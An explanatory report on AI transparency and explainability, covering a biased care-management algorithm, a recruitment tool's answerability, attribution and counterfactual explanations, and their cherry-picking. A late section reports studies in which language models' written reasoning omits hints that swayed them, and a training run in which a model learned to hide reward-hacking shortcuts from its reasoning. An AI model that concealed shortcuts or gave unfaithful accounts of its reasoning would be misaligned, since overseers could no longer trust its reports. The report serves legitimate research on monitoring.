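If Optum had published the complete formula, readers would have seen that it did not use race and that its inputs were ordinary facts from insurance claims. Anyone who tested it against later spending would have found that it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Publishing the formula could therefore have reassured people that the algorithm was fair.

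The evidence against the formula came from outside it. The researchers needed health records to show that patients with the same score were not equally ill, and spending data to show that equally ill patients did not receive equally expensive care.

Even with this evidence, someone has to decide what the programme is for. Predicting cost made some sense, since the programme aimed partly to save money and sicker patients cost more on average. But care management works mainly by preventing medical crises, so the developer could have predicted only the avoidable costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. It could also have predicted illness directly. Obermeyer and colleagues found that algorithms with these different targets performed similarly in many respects but selected groups with very different racial compositions. Data can show the effects of each choice, but not whether the hospital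 should put savings or need first.

Hayes and colleagues draw on distinctions by the philosophers Loi, Ferrario and Viganò that help locate the problem. Value transparency concerns a system's goal and why anyone thinks it worthwhile. Translation transparency concerns how developers turned that goal into something a machine can process. Performance transparency concerns how well the system works, including its error rates for different groups. In the care-management case, the goal of helping patients with complex needs was widely known. The problem arose in translation, when the developer turned "complex needs" into "high future costs".

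The researchers still needed to know the target. Without it, they could have shown that Black patients were sicker at the same score, but they could not have explained why or known what to change.

### Is transparency morally neutral?

The example might seem to support a stronger claim, that transparency has no moral character of its own and that the ethical question alone determines which information matters. Hosain, Anik and colleagues (2023), in *Path To Gain Functional Transparency In Artificial Intelligence With Meaningful Explainability*, call transparency "morally neutral" and say that the relevance of information depends on the ethical question at hand. They cite no source for this, but the passage closely follows the University of Helsinki's *Transparency in AI*, a chapter of a free online course that calls transparency "ethically neutral". FCAI's *The Ethics of AI online course*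 (2020) announced the course in November 2020, and the cognitive scientist Anna-Mari Rusanen led the work on it, according to FCAI's *Understanding the ethics of artificial intelligence is becoming a necessary civic skill*. (FCAI is the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence.)

The Helsinki chapter appears to be the original source of the claim in this form, though the idea is older. Turilli and Floridi had argued only that transparency can be neutral, not that it always is.

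The chapter lists three issues where transparency is relevant: the justification of decisions, people's right to know how others make decisions about them, and the duty to understand the consequences of technology. Each would require different information about the care-management algorithm. To justify a decision, the hospital would have to explain why it did not offer a particular patient a place. The right to know would cover what the hospital infers about patients from their insurance claims. Understanding the consequences would require a comparison of Black and White patients like the one Obermeyer and colleagues made.

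This supports the claim about relevance, but it does not show that transparency is morally neutral. What counts as an honest answer also depends on the question, and few people would conclude that honesty is morally neutral. Hayes (2020), in *An ethical intuitionist account of transparency of algorithms and its gradations*, uses an early version of the same three-part definition but rejects neutrality, treating transparency as both a value and an ethical principle. People can therefore agree that the ethical question determines what a hospital must show but disagree about whether transparency has moral weight of its own.

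### Transparency as answerability

Hayes and colleagues offer no procedure for checking whether a system can answer a given question. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström and colleagues try to provide one. They define a system as transparent to people in a given role to the degree that those people can get their legitimate questions answered. A question is legitimate if someone needs to ask it because of the role's rights, obligations or practical responsibilities.

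The method starts with a diagram of the whole decision process, including the parts people carry out. The diagram shows where information sits, such as in a CV or a score, and the steps that turn one piece of information into another. A question then becomes a set of alternatives, Q₁ to Qₖ, for what the process might be like. If S is the set of possible processes that fit what is known about the system, the question is settled when every process in S falls under the same answer, that is, when S ⊆ Qᵢ for exactly one i. It is partly settled if the known facts rule out at least one alternative but leave several open.

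Brännström and colleagues applied this to the municipality's recruitment tool. The tool interviews candidates by chat and scores their answers. One question was whether it used the candidate's CV for scoring. The design contains no path from the CV to the score, so the answer is no. Another question was whether scoring was automatic. The design includes three automatic routes and one in which a human evaluator scores the answers, so answering for a particular candidate requires a record of that candidate's case as well as the diagram.

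The method therefore separates what people know about a system's design from what they can see of its operation. It also limits what people can conclude from partial knowledge. If a recruiter can see six factors that feed into a score, but a hidden seventh might override them, the recruiter cannot conclude that the six produced the score.

In EU law, the company that develops a tool is the provider and the organisation that uses it is the deployer. Many questions cross the boundary between them, and the answers depend on how the deployer installs the tool. The researchers compared three options for the municipality:

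- The tool collects applications and removes candidates who lack mandatory qualifications, and staff assess everyone else. Recruiters can answer their questions as well as they could before.
- The tool's scores replace the separate scores that the recruiter and hiring manager used to give, but the two still meet to choose a shortlist. The recruiter, who no longer scores candidates independently, can then only partly answer whether a candidate meets the criteria.
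- The tool's ranking decides who gets an interview. No member of staff sees the candidates below the cut-off, and the recruiter cannot tell whether those candidates met the criteria.

The tool is identical in all three cases, so assessing the tool alone would miss these differences. More automation made some questions harder to answer, but it made past decisions easier to reconstruct. The existing process relied on informal meetings that left few records, so an HR manager could not reconstruct a past decision. With the tool's scores on file, the manager could partly do so.

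Recruiters could not know that the provider sent some candidates' answers to outside human evaluators, who scored them differently from the software. Because of the analysis, the provider had to disclose which candidates these were, and the municipality began to keep records of its informal decisions.

This evidence comes from one case, and the researchers themselves judged which questions the system could answer. Brännström also co-owns the firm that carried out the assessment. The method does not test whether people would understand the answers, so it covers only part of the definition by Hayes and colleagues. But it identifies specific missing information, which a general commitment to transparency would not.

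The same analysis would apply to the care-management algorithm. Optum, the provider, chose to predict cost, and the hospital, the deployer, chose what to do with patients above each threshold. A patient who asks why they were not offered a place needs information about both choices, and neither organisation's documents would necessarily contain all of it.

### Who gets to name the purpose?

If the purpose of disclosure determines what must be shown, whoever chooses the purpose can control what others see. Suppose Optum had said the purpose was to show hospitals that its algorithm predicted costs accurately. The published figures could then have been relevant, understandable and sufficient, and the algorithm would have counted as transparent for that purpose without anyone having to mention that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

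The definition does not prevent this. Hayes and colleagues reduce the danger by counting civil society groups as audiences with their own purposes, and by recognising that journalists and whistleblowers can supply information without the owner's cooperation. They also want organisations to document and justify any limits on access. Brännström and colleagues tie legitimate questions to rights and duties that existed before the AI system, so a provider cannot remove a candidate's right to equal treatment by choosing a definition that excludes it. But they acknowledge that their method does not determine which questions are legitimate. In the municipality, they interviewed recruiters, hiring managers, technical staff and provider representatives. They list no candidates among the interviewees, although their analysis assigns questions to candidates.

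Dropping the purpose from the definition would not solve the problem, because even an organisation that promises to publish everything has to decide what to record. A hospital that never records race, for example, has already ruled out some questions. A stated purpose at least gives critics something to dispute. A patients' group could tell Optum that it wants to know about illness, not cost, and show that it cannot learn this from the published figures. The objection is a good reason to let several parties name purposes, including people who have no say in how the system works.

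### Questions that nobody planned

A second objection is that some wrongs come to light only when people ask questions that no one anticipated. Brännström and colleagues accept that some questions are "not yet posable" because the person who would ask them lacks the necessary distinctions. A recruiter who assumes that software scored every candidate will not ask which ones a human scored. A list of legitimate questions drawn up in advance could easily omit that question.

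Obermeyer and colleagues set out to compare Black and White patients, a question they had planned but the developer had not. But they could investigate the cause only because they had the algorithm's inputs, scores and target, along with patients' later health and costs. When they found a gap in health but none in cost, they could test other targets and examine what doctors did with the scores. A report prepared to answer their first question would probably not have contained what they needed for the later ones.

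One reply is that open-ended inquiry can be a purpose. The object would be the algorithm and its effects, the audience would be independent researchers or journalists, and the purpose would be to look for problems nobody has identified yet. Sufficient information would mean detailed records that investigators can search and combine, rather than a summary someone else has selected. Larsson and Heintz cite a similar idea, that algorithms need a "critical audience".

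The reply works but stretches the definition. Hayes and colleagues say that transparency implies a well-bounded question, which determines what information is relevant. An open-ended inquiry has no such question, so almost anything might turn out to be relevant. Such an inquiry also fits poorly with a method that represents each question as a list of possible answers. The best available test may be whether an investigator could use the records to reconstruct past decisions and follow up a suspicion.

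If relevance no longer limits what people can see, something else has to protect privacy. A hospital cannot publish thousands of patients' medical records just because a journalist might find something in them. It can give qualified researchers access under a duty of confidentiality, provided they are free to choose their own questions and publish what they find. The patient who wants to know why the hospital did not offer them a place needs far less information, and thousands of other people's records would not help them.

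## What can an explanation of a single AI decision tell its reader?

When a lender refuses a loan, the applicant usually wants to know about that one decision, not the lender's system in general. Explanations of a single decision come in four main forms. If the model is simple enough, the applicant can read the calculation directly. Feature attribution reports how much each fact about the applicant raised or lowered the score. A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have reversed the decision. If a language model made the decision, the applicant may be able to read the reasoning it wrote before answering.

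An invented lender shows how the forms differ. It scores applicants with this formula:

score = 0.4 × income + 2 × years in current job − 0.6 × debt

The formula counts income and debt in thousands of pounds, and the lender accepts anyone who scores at least 20. One applicant earns £40,000, has spent three years in the same job and owes £10,000. The score is 16 + 6 − 6 = 16, so the lender refuses.

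### Reading the model itself

An applicant who has the formula can redo the calculation. Suppose £7,000 of the recorded debt belongs to someone else. With a debt of £3,000, the score would be 16 + 6 − 1.8 = 20.2, and the lender should have said yes. The applicant can also work out the effect of any change. A pay rise of £5,000 and one more year in the job would add 2 points each, and together they would be just enough.

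Other interpretable models include short decision trees, which sort applicants by a few yes-or-no questions, and additive models, which score each input separately and add up the points. The points don't have to rise or fall in a straight line with the input. The first £1,000 of debt might lose an applicant no points and the tenth might lose them many, but a reader could still look up each contribution on a graph. Size also matters, since nobody could follow a tree with thousands of branches.

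The formula explains the lender's decision but not the applicant's finances. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, distinguish the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". The formula answers the first question completely. It takes off 6 points for debt, but it cannot show that this applicant would struggle to repay. AI systems often rely on facts that tend to accompany an outcome without causing it, and can still predict accurately, so people who expect an explanation to reveal causes in the world may read too much into it.

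### Dividing the score among the inputs

Feature attribution starts from a baseline, such as the score of an average applicant, and divides the difference between that baseline and the score being explained among the inputs. With the lender's formula, this takes only subtraction and multiplication. Suppose the average applicant earns £50,000, has five years in the job and owes £5,000, for a score of 27. The refused applicant earns £10,000 less, which accounts for 0.4 × (40 − 50) = −4 points. The other inputs work the same way.

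| Baseline | Baseline score | Income | Years in job | Debt | Applicant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (£50,000, 5 years, £5,000) | 27 | −4 | −4 | −3 | 16 |
| Narrowly accepted applicant (£40,000, 4 years, £4,000) | 21.6 | 0 | −2 | −3.6 | 16 |

Compared with the average applicant, income and time in the job are equally the main reasons for the low score, and debt matters least. Compared with someone the lender narrowly accepted, debt is the main reason and income plays no part. Both rows are correct. The first explains why the applicant scored below a typical person, and the second explains why the applicant failed when someone similar passed.

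In more complicated models, the effect of one input depends on the others, so the method needs a rule for sharing out joint effects. SHAP, the most widely used attribution method, borrows one from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a jointly earned sum among the players. The attribution for input j is

φⱼ = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that leaves out j, and v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have values from the baseline population. In effect, the method switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, records how much the score changes when it switches j, and averages that change over every possible order.

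Suppose the lender adds a 4-point penalty for anyone who earns less than £45,000 and owes more than £8,000. The applicant's score drops to 12. If the method starts from the average applicant, neither the lower income nor the higher debt triggers the penalty alone. The penalty appears only when the method has changed both to the applicant's values. Each is changed second in half of the orders, so each gets half of the penalty. The attributions become −6 for income, −4 for years in the job and −5 for debt.

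These numbers do not measure how much a change would raise the score. Debt has an attribution of −5, but reducing it to the average of £5,000 would raise the score by 7 points, because it would remove the whole penalty as well as the ordinary 3 points. An applicant who used the attributions to decide what to fix would underestimate the benefit of paying down debt.

### Naming a change that would reverse the decision

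Under the original formula, the applicant needs 4 more points. They could get them by earning £10,000 more, staying in the job for two more years or owing about £6,700 less. Each of these is a counterfactual explanation, which an applicant can use without knowing the formula.

Counterfactual methods usually look for the smallest change, but which change is smallest depends on the measure. All three changes here alter one input, so they tie if the measure is the number of inputs changed. If the lender treats £1,000 as equal to one year in the job, the two extra years are the smallest change, but if it treats £10,000 as equal to one year, the debt reduction is the smallest. Changes can also be combined. With £1,000 equal to one year, the nearest acceptable applicant in straight-line distance has about 21 more months in the job, £354 more income and £531 less debt, which would be odd advice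 to give someone.

Nobody can solve for the answer this way when the model is complicated, so software searches for it by trying altered applications, usually without checking every possibility. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* that a small change in the search's settings, or in the random numbers it uses, can produce a substantially different explanation.

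### The written reasoning of a language model

Suppose the lender replaces the formula with a large language model that reads each application. The model might write that the income is adequate but the debt is high for someone three years into a job, and then recommend refusal. Many current models write out steps like these, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it, so the written steps can influence the answer.

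However, the steps do not record the whole calculation, so the applicant's surname or postcode could affect the recommendation without appearing in them. If the lender asked the model afterwards why it recommended refusal, the reply would be a post-hoc explanation, like an attribution, because it would be new text written after the decision.

### How researchers test faithfulness

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the process that produced the output. Martens and colleagues give the example of an explanation of a credit decision that cites "employment stability" when the model does not use it. Unfaithful explanations can be more persuasive than faithful ones. A doctor might follow flawed advice because the explanation fits the doctor's existing beliefs, even though the model's calculation does not.

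An interpretable model is its own explanation, so an inspector would only need to check that the lender uses the formula it shows. The inspector could run past applications through the formula and compare the results with the lender's decisions. A counterfactual is almost as easy to check. Someone can submit the altered application to the model, and if it passes, the counterfactual is true.

Attributions are harder to check. One approach is to change the inputs with high attributions and see whether this affects the output more than changing the others does. Researchers can also build a model whose workings they already know, like the lender's formula, and see whether the attribution method recovers them. The first approach can fail because altered applications may be unlike any real one, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Hinns and colleagues cite earlier research that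 exploited this weakness to show that a model can discriminate against real people and still get innocent-looking attributions, because SHAP tests the model partly on unrealistic cases.

For written reasoning, researchers usually plant something that changes the model's answer and then check whether the text mentions it.

### Explanations that suit the explainer

A true explanation can mislead if the explainer chose it from many true ones. In a fictional example by Hinns and colleagues, Alice asks why Bob's model refused her a loan. Bob tells her that she would have succeeded with up to €10,000 more income and two more years of work. He does not tell her that she would also have succeeded if she had been a man. Bob had said he preferred explanations with fewer changes, so he should have given her the one about being a man.

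Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking by this kind of mismatch. The explainer states a procedure for generating explanations and a rule for ranking them, and any explanation that does not rank first under the rule is cherry-picked. But an explainer can choose the rule after seeing the candidates. In another of their examples, the model refuses a 30-year-old woman who has a temporary job and earns €25,000. The counterfactual with the fewest changes would raise her income to €28,000 and make her a man. A second would give her €1,000 more income, a permanent job and one more year of age. The second changes three inputs instead of two, but it ranks first if the explainer measures distance on a standard scale, where its distance is 1.025 and the other's is 1.044. Both rules are respectable, so an auditor who learns only of the second rule has no obvious reason to be suspicious.

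The researchers also tested whether auditors could detect cherry-picking with three levels of access, from the explanation alone to the full procedure. Detection often failed even with full access. On the usual measures of quality, the ordinary variation between valid counterfactuals was often larger than the effect of cherry-picking. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend standard, reproducible procedures rather than attempts to catch cherry-picking afterwards.

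Attributions also leave room for choice, and the invented lender could report whichever baseline it liked. If it feared complaints that its points for time in a job hurt parents who return to work, it could compare applicants with the narrowly accepted applicant, a baseline that ranks debt as the top factor.

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, found an even less conspicuous way to alter an explanation. They trained a model on American census survey data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. For one person, SHAP ranked age as the most important input. The researchers then grouped ages into 12 equal ranges, without changing the model or the SHAP software, and age dropped to fifth place. When age ranked first, grouping frequently lowered it by three to five places. Merging White and Black people, or White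 and Asian people, into one category could reduce the measured importance of race to almost nothing. An analyst might group data in these ways for ordinary reasons, which makes it hard to prove that anyone intended to hide discrimination.

An explanation can also vary even when nobody is trying to mislead. Exact SHAP values often take too long to compute, so software estimates them from random samples. Martens and colleagues point out that running the software twice on the same refusal can produce two different sets of "important" inputs.

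This research shows what an explainer could do and how hard it would be to detect, but not how often lenders do it. Alice and Bob are fictional, and Hwang and colleagues used public data, not a lender's own system. Still, explainers often have an obvious motive, since an honest explanation might be evidence against them in court.

### What the reader can safely infer

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) shows that what an applicant learns about the model from an explanation depends on what they knew beforehand, even if the explanation is faithful and nobody chose it selectively.

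They start with every model the lender might be using, given what the reader knows. Learning the decision narrows these to the models that would give this applicant the same result, called F_predict. Learning the explanation narrows them again to the models that also fit the explanation, called F_explain. The explanation is informative if it further limits what the model might decide about other people. More precisely, if other cases are sampled at random, there must be some chance that the models in F_explain allow fewer patterns of decisions across those cases than the models in F_predict do.

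By this standard, the usual methods are uninformative when the model could be arbitrarily complicated. Günther and colleagues prove this for counterfactuals when the reader knows only that the score changes smoothly, and for SHAP when the reader knows only that the model is a decision tree of unknown size. A very irregular model might accept the applicant at an income of exactly £50,000 and refuse them at £50,100. The counterfactual would be true, but the reader could not reliably infer anything from it about anyone who differed even slightly. Counterfactuals become informative if the rate at which the score can change is limited, and SHAP values become informative if the tree is shallow.

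On their own, the three counterfactuals only describe three hypothetical applicants, but background knowledge can make them more informative. An applicant can work out every weight in the lender's formula from them if they know that the formula multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and that they scored 16 when they needed 20. An extra £10,000 of income would have closed the 4-point gap, so each £1,000 is worth 0.4 points. The same division gives 2 points for a year in the job and 0.6 for £1,000 of debt.

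Lenders are unlikely to use models as erratic as those in the proofs. The result is still a problem for the applicant, who cannot tell from the explanation whether the model is erratic.

### Explanation Cards

Much the same research group proposes a remedy in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026). Whoever provides an explanation would add a plain statement of what readers can and cannot conclude from it. The provider, unlike the applicant, has the model and can test how it behaves near the applicant's case.

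The paper's first example is a 32-year-old loan applicant who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in the bank. The bank refuses the loan and advises raising the balance to $14,000. The applicant plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. This plan assumes monotonicity, meaning that going beyond the target does no harm, so a balance of $16,000 or a higher income would also succeed. It also assumes stability of the counterfactual, meaning that the advice will still hold when other facts, such as age, have changed. The applicant may also assume that similar people would get similar advice, which the paper calls stability around the input. All three assumptions can fail when the model is complicated.

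To make a sample card, the researchers trained a decision tree on a set of German credit records. The card advises an applicant without savings to open a savings account and put in 100 Deutschmarks. It then adds that:

- the advice holds for any savings above 100 Deutschmarks, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account;
- housing and other loans make no difference;
- changes in other facts, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, may alter the decision;
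- applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and similarly low savings get the same refusal and the same advice.

The warning about the checking account is especially useful because few people would guess that opening one could undo the benefit of saving, and the counterfactual alone would not have revealed this.

A card would also help the invented applicant. If they reduce their debt to £3,300, they will barely pass, and a pay cut of £1,000 would lead to another refusal. A card could include this warning and a safer target, such as a debt of £2,000. Their score would then be 20.8, and they would still pass after a pay cut of £2,000.

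The second sample card is for a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. Suppose the SHAP value for age is negative for a 43-year-old patient and zero for a 53-year-old. The doctor cannot infer from this that the model would assign the younger patient a higher risk at 53, because the attributions for other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, may also change with age. The paper shows a case in which the plotted SHAP values rise with age while the prediction for the patient falls.

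The card therefore takes the 50 most similar patients, varies their ages and plots how much the predictions change. The doctor can read the SHAP values roughly as they appear only if the results stay within a narrow band. This reading is exact only for additive models, in which each input's contribution depends on that input alone. Günther and colleagues also prove that if each SHAP value in some region depends almost entirely on its own input, a simple additive model approximates the original there.

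The proposal assigns the work to whoever has the information, and a lender could generate much of the text automatically. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether the cards prevent misunderstandings, and they admit that the SHAP card is fairly technical. The cards also do little to prevent cherry-picking. Bob could give Alice a card that accurately described how stable his advice was without mentioning that she would have succeeded if she were a man. To prevent this, someone would have to set the method for choosing explanations before anyone saw the results, as Hinns and colleagues recommend.

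### Does written reasoning reveal what swayed the model?

To test whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful, researchers often ask the model a multiple-choice question with a hint towards one answer. If the hint changes the answer, the reasoning should mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that earlier tests of this kind had covered only two models, both from early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint as little as 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Young extended the test to 12 openly available models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, including a user's stated opinion and information the model should not have had. Faithfulness varied with the model's design, its training and the kind of hint, so a good result for one model is weak evidence that another model's reasoning is faithful.

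*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers inserted text into models' reasoning and then asked the models to explain their answers. The insertions reliably changed the answers, but the explanations rarely mentioned them. Models disclosed an insertion somewhat more often when it was plausible, and most almost never did so when it was blatantly inappropriate and obviously responsible for the answer. A lender that wants to know why its model refused someone should therefore keep the original reasoning and not rely on asking the model later.

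Training can also make the original reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts are ways to score well in training without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. The penalty taught the model to write less about shortcuts rather than avoid them. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

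Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a run that penalised the model's reasoning text, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The comparison supports Google's conclusion that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less, although the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model. Google gave this result as an example of why it does not deliberately penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

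Some of a model's reasoning may never become text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called "recurrent depth", which lets it work partly outside the usual step-by-step reasoning.

These tests mostly measure omissions, and incomplete reasoning can still be useful. Before the penalty took effect in Google's run, almost nine in ten of the model's shortcuts appeared in its reasoning. A developer who searches thousands of such texts for cheating would find plenty of it, but a loan applicant has only one text and cannot tell whether it omits the fact that decided the application.

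## Must an accurate AI system also be explainable?

Explanations of single AI decisions can be incomplete, unfaithful or chosen to suit whoever gives them. A lender or hospital might do better to show that its system is usually right than to explain each decision. Several philosophers defend this position, mostly with examples from medicine. Critics reply that an accurate system does not guarantee good decisions, because people have to use it. Other philosophers think people mainly need to know why a decision is correct, regardless of how the system reached it.

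### The case for reliability

London (2019) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that doctors have often used effective treatments without knowing why they worked. Suppose a complex model finds 95 of every 100 cancers in a set of scans, and a model that doctors can follow finds 90. A hospital that chooses the second model gets an explanation for every result but misses twice as many cancers. London concludes that accuracy should come before explainability in areas of medicine where the underlying causes are not understood.

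The argument matters only where hospitals have to choose between accuracy and explainability. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, cites several studies that found no clear tendency for explainable models to be less accurate. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, add that simple models are hard to build for images and text. The choice is therefore more likely to arise with scans than with loan applications.

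The philosophers Durán and Jongsma developed the appeal to reliability into a theory called computational reliabilism. On this theory, a doctor can justifiably believe that a chemotherapy dose is right if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. The developers must also have used sound methods to specify, code and maintain the system, and its output must be a plausible guide to what the user wants to know. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs would fail the last requirement even if it scored well on tests, because experts have good grounds to think that faces do not reveal criminality. The theory does not require an explanation of the calculation, but it still requires some transparency, since somebody has to see the test results and know how the developers worked.

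Krishnan argues that an auditor can check whether an unexplained system discriminates by comparing its results for different groups, and that engineers can correct many disparities without understanding the calculation. The study of the care-management algorithm partly supports this, since a comparison of patients revealed the bias but not its cause.

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that whether a decision needs an explanation depends on the decision itself, not on who or what makes it. A parent expects a child to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing. Likewise, a bank owes an applicant an explanation for refusing a loan, whether a person or a program refused it. The bank need not explain why a program blocked a card after a suspicious payment, because the customer can just confirm the payment. If a decision requires an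 explanation, Robbins would not let opaque machine learning make it, however reliable it is.

Robbins also argues that a loan officer can judge an AI system's explanation only by knowing which considerations are acceptable. If the bank already knows that, programmers could write those considerations into ordinary rules, and the bank would not need machine learning. Babic and colleagues reply that people can know which facts should count without knowing how much weight each deserves. A law school might agree to consider only college grades and an admission test, then use machine learning to find the best way to combine them.

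In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) argues that the answer depends on whether anyone can check the system's output. If a program flags a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it was right, so an explanation adds nothing of ethical value. Nobody can check in the same way whether a hiring program chose the best candidate, because people reasonably disagree about what makes a candidate good. The considerations behind the choice then matter a great deal, but Robbins thinks that post-hoc explanations cannot supply them. He compares such explanations to the guesses of an outside committee that never spoke to the people who did the hiring.

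However, the biopsy checks only the moles that the program flags. If the program classifies a mole as harmless, the doctor may not order a biopsy, and a missed cancer could go unnoticed for years. Robbins's earlier paper mentions that a mole-classifying program performed poorly on dark skin, so the missed cancers could fall mainly on one group of patients. An explanation might not reveal these errors either. To find them, the hospital would have to follow up patients whose moles the program had cleared.

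### Do people meet the standard themselves?

Zerilli and colleagues argue that calls for explainable AI often hold machines to a higher standard than people. Babic and colleagues make a similar point about judges. An American appeal court usually reviews the reasons a trial judge gave and does not try to discover what actually motivated the decision, which even the judge may not know. Babic and colleagues also note that people have trusted paracetamol for decades, although scientists still do not fully understand how it relieves pain.

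The comparison with medicines also shows what evidence of reliability should look like. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, whereas a test on stored scans measures only how often the system gives the right answer, not what doctors do with those answers. To meet the same standard, a hospital would need to compare patients whose doctors use the system with patients whose doctors don't.

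Buijsman accepts that people often explain their decisions badly, but notes that colleagues can still examine the reasons they give and disagree. Giving and following explanations takes effort, so Buijsman infers that people would probably not bother if it did not improve decisions. The inference is weak, since people also explain themselves out of politeness or to avoid blame.

A better reason to expect more from machines is their reach. One judge's prejudice affects the cases in that judge's court, but a faulty program can repeat the same mistake in every court that uses it. This justifies more testing and closer monitoring than any single judge receives, though it does not show that the program must explain each result.

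### Accurate advice can lead to bad decisions

In his main reply, Buijsman grants that outcomes are what matter but argues that they depend on how people use a system's advice as well as on its accuracy. In high-risk settings, a person usually makes the final decision, and EU law requires human oversight. People can ignore good advice or follow bad advice, and either mistake can cancel the benefit of a more accurate system.

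Buijsman supports this with experiments from 2019 to 2024, so the AI systems in them are older than today's. In a 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then saw the answer of an AI system that was 86% accurate and could change their own. They earned extra money for correct answers. They were right 55.5% of the time without the AI's help and 53.9% with it. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

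Stubbornness explains why people gained so little, but not why they did slightly worse. The AI was about 30 percentage points more accurate than they were. If they had switched to its answer in 28% of disagreements, regardless of whether it was right, they would have gained about 28% of that difference and reached roughly 64% accuracy. Either they were more likely to switch when the AI was wrong, or the AI was less accurate on the reviews they saw than it was overall.

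Other experiments found that people adjusted only slightly to a system's accuracy. Yin and colleagues (2019) told some participants that a model was 95% accurate and others that it was 60% accurate. The first group agreed with it 81% of the time and the second group 75%. The difference widened after participants saw how the model actually performed. Agreement settled at around 75% when the model was right 55% of the time and at 85–90% when it was always right.

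Accurate systems can also make people careless. Dell'Acqua (2022) asked 181 professional recruiters to evaluate 44 job candidates with AI help. Those with an 85% accurate system spent less time, clicked less and did worse overall than those with a 75% accurate one. More experienced recruiters did better with the weaker system but worse with the stronger one. Dell'Acqua, quoted by Buijsman, explains that experienced recruiters were more likely to think independently, which helps only when the advice is poor enough to need correcting.

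A 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants shows that the task matters too. GPT-4, then a leading language model, improved individual performance on product innovation by 40%. On business problems for which it missed some of the context, consultants who used it did 23% worse than those who worked without it. A short training session on using it seems to have widened the gap. Trained consultants did 29% worse than those without AI, and untrained users 16% worse. Buijsman thinks the trained consultants probably copied its answers more readily.

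These results show that a hospital cannot infer the quality of its decisions from the accuracy of its software, but they do not yet show that the software should be explainable. For hotel reviews alone, the obvious improvement would be to let the 86% accurate system decide without people. Keeping people involved in decisions about loans or diagnoses therefore needs another justification, such as their ability to notice unusual cases or to answer for the decision.

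### Do explanations help people use the advice?

The evidence suggests that the most common kinds of explanation help users little. Buijsman cites several experiments in which showing people feature attributions or counterfactuals alongside the AI's output did little or nothing to improve their reliance on it or their overall performance. Robbins cites a 2024 study in which even people with advanced knowledge of mathematics and machine learning found SHAP explanations confusing and performed no better with them.

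Buijsman replies that the participants had not understood the systems. Understanding should let people predict what an AI will do with new cases, and the explanations did not help the participants do this. If he is right, the experiments tested failed explanations and provide little evidence about successful ones. That is fair, but it makes the claim hard to refute, since a defender could dismiss any disappointing result by saying that the explanation had failed. A proper test would first establish that people understood the explanation and then see whether they made better decisions.

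Explanations have worked better in some experiments. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and de Jong and colleagues (2025) designed explanations for particular tasks to make the AI easier to check. Buijsman reports that these explanations reduced overreliance and improved performance. In an experiment by Spatola (2024), people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on it more, and kept doing so after its accuracy fell.

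The difference may lie in whether the explanation lets someone check the answer. If an AI system identifies an unfair clause in a contract, it can point to the clause, and a lawyer can read it. If it predicts that a loan applicant will probably default, a list of the facts that lowered the score does not let the loan officer check the prediction, and might only make it seem more authoritative. An employer or regulator that requires explanations should therefore test whether they help people reject more wrong advice, not just whether they make people feel more confident.

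Buijsman also argues that explanations help people correct mistakes after a decision. To correct a wrong fact, people only need to know which data the lender used, but someone who accepts the facts and disputes the reasoning needs to know what the reasoning was. Explanations can also help engineers repair a system. Engineers could easily guess why Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light, but most errors are less obvious. Buijsman admits that even a good explanation may not tell engineers how to fix the fault, since often all they can do is retrain the system on different data.

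### Justification instead of explanation

Babic and colleagues distinguish motivating reasons, which lead someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of an action. They imagine a man who suspects he has an infection and donates blood to find out, because this is easier than going to his doctor for a test. His motive explains what he did but does not justify it, because donating put other people at risk and the doctor's test would not have. Similarly, an accurate account of how an AI system reached a decision might not show that the decision was right.

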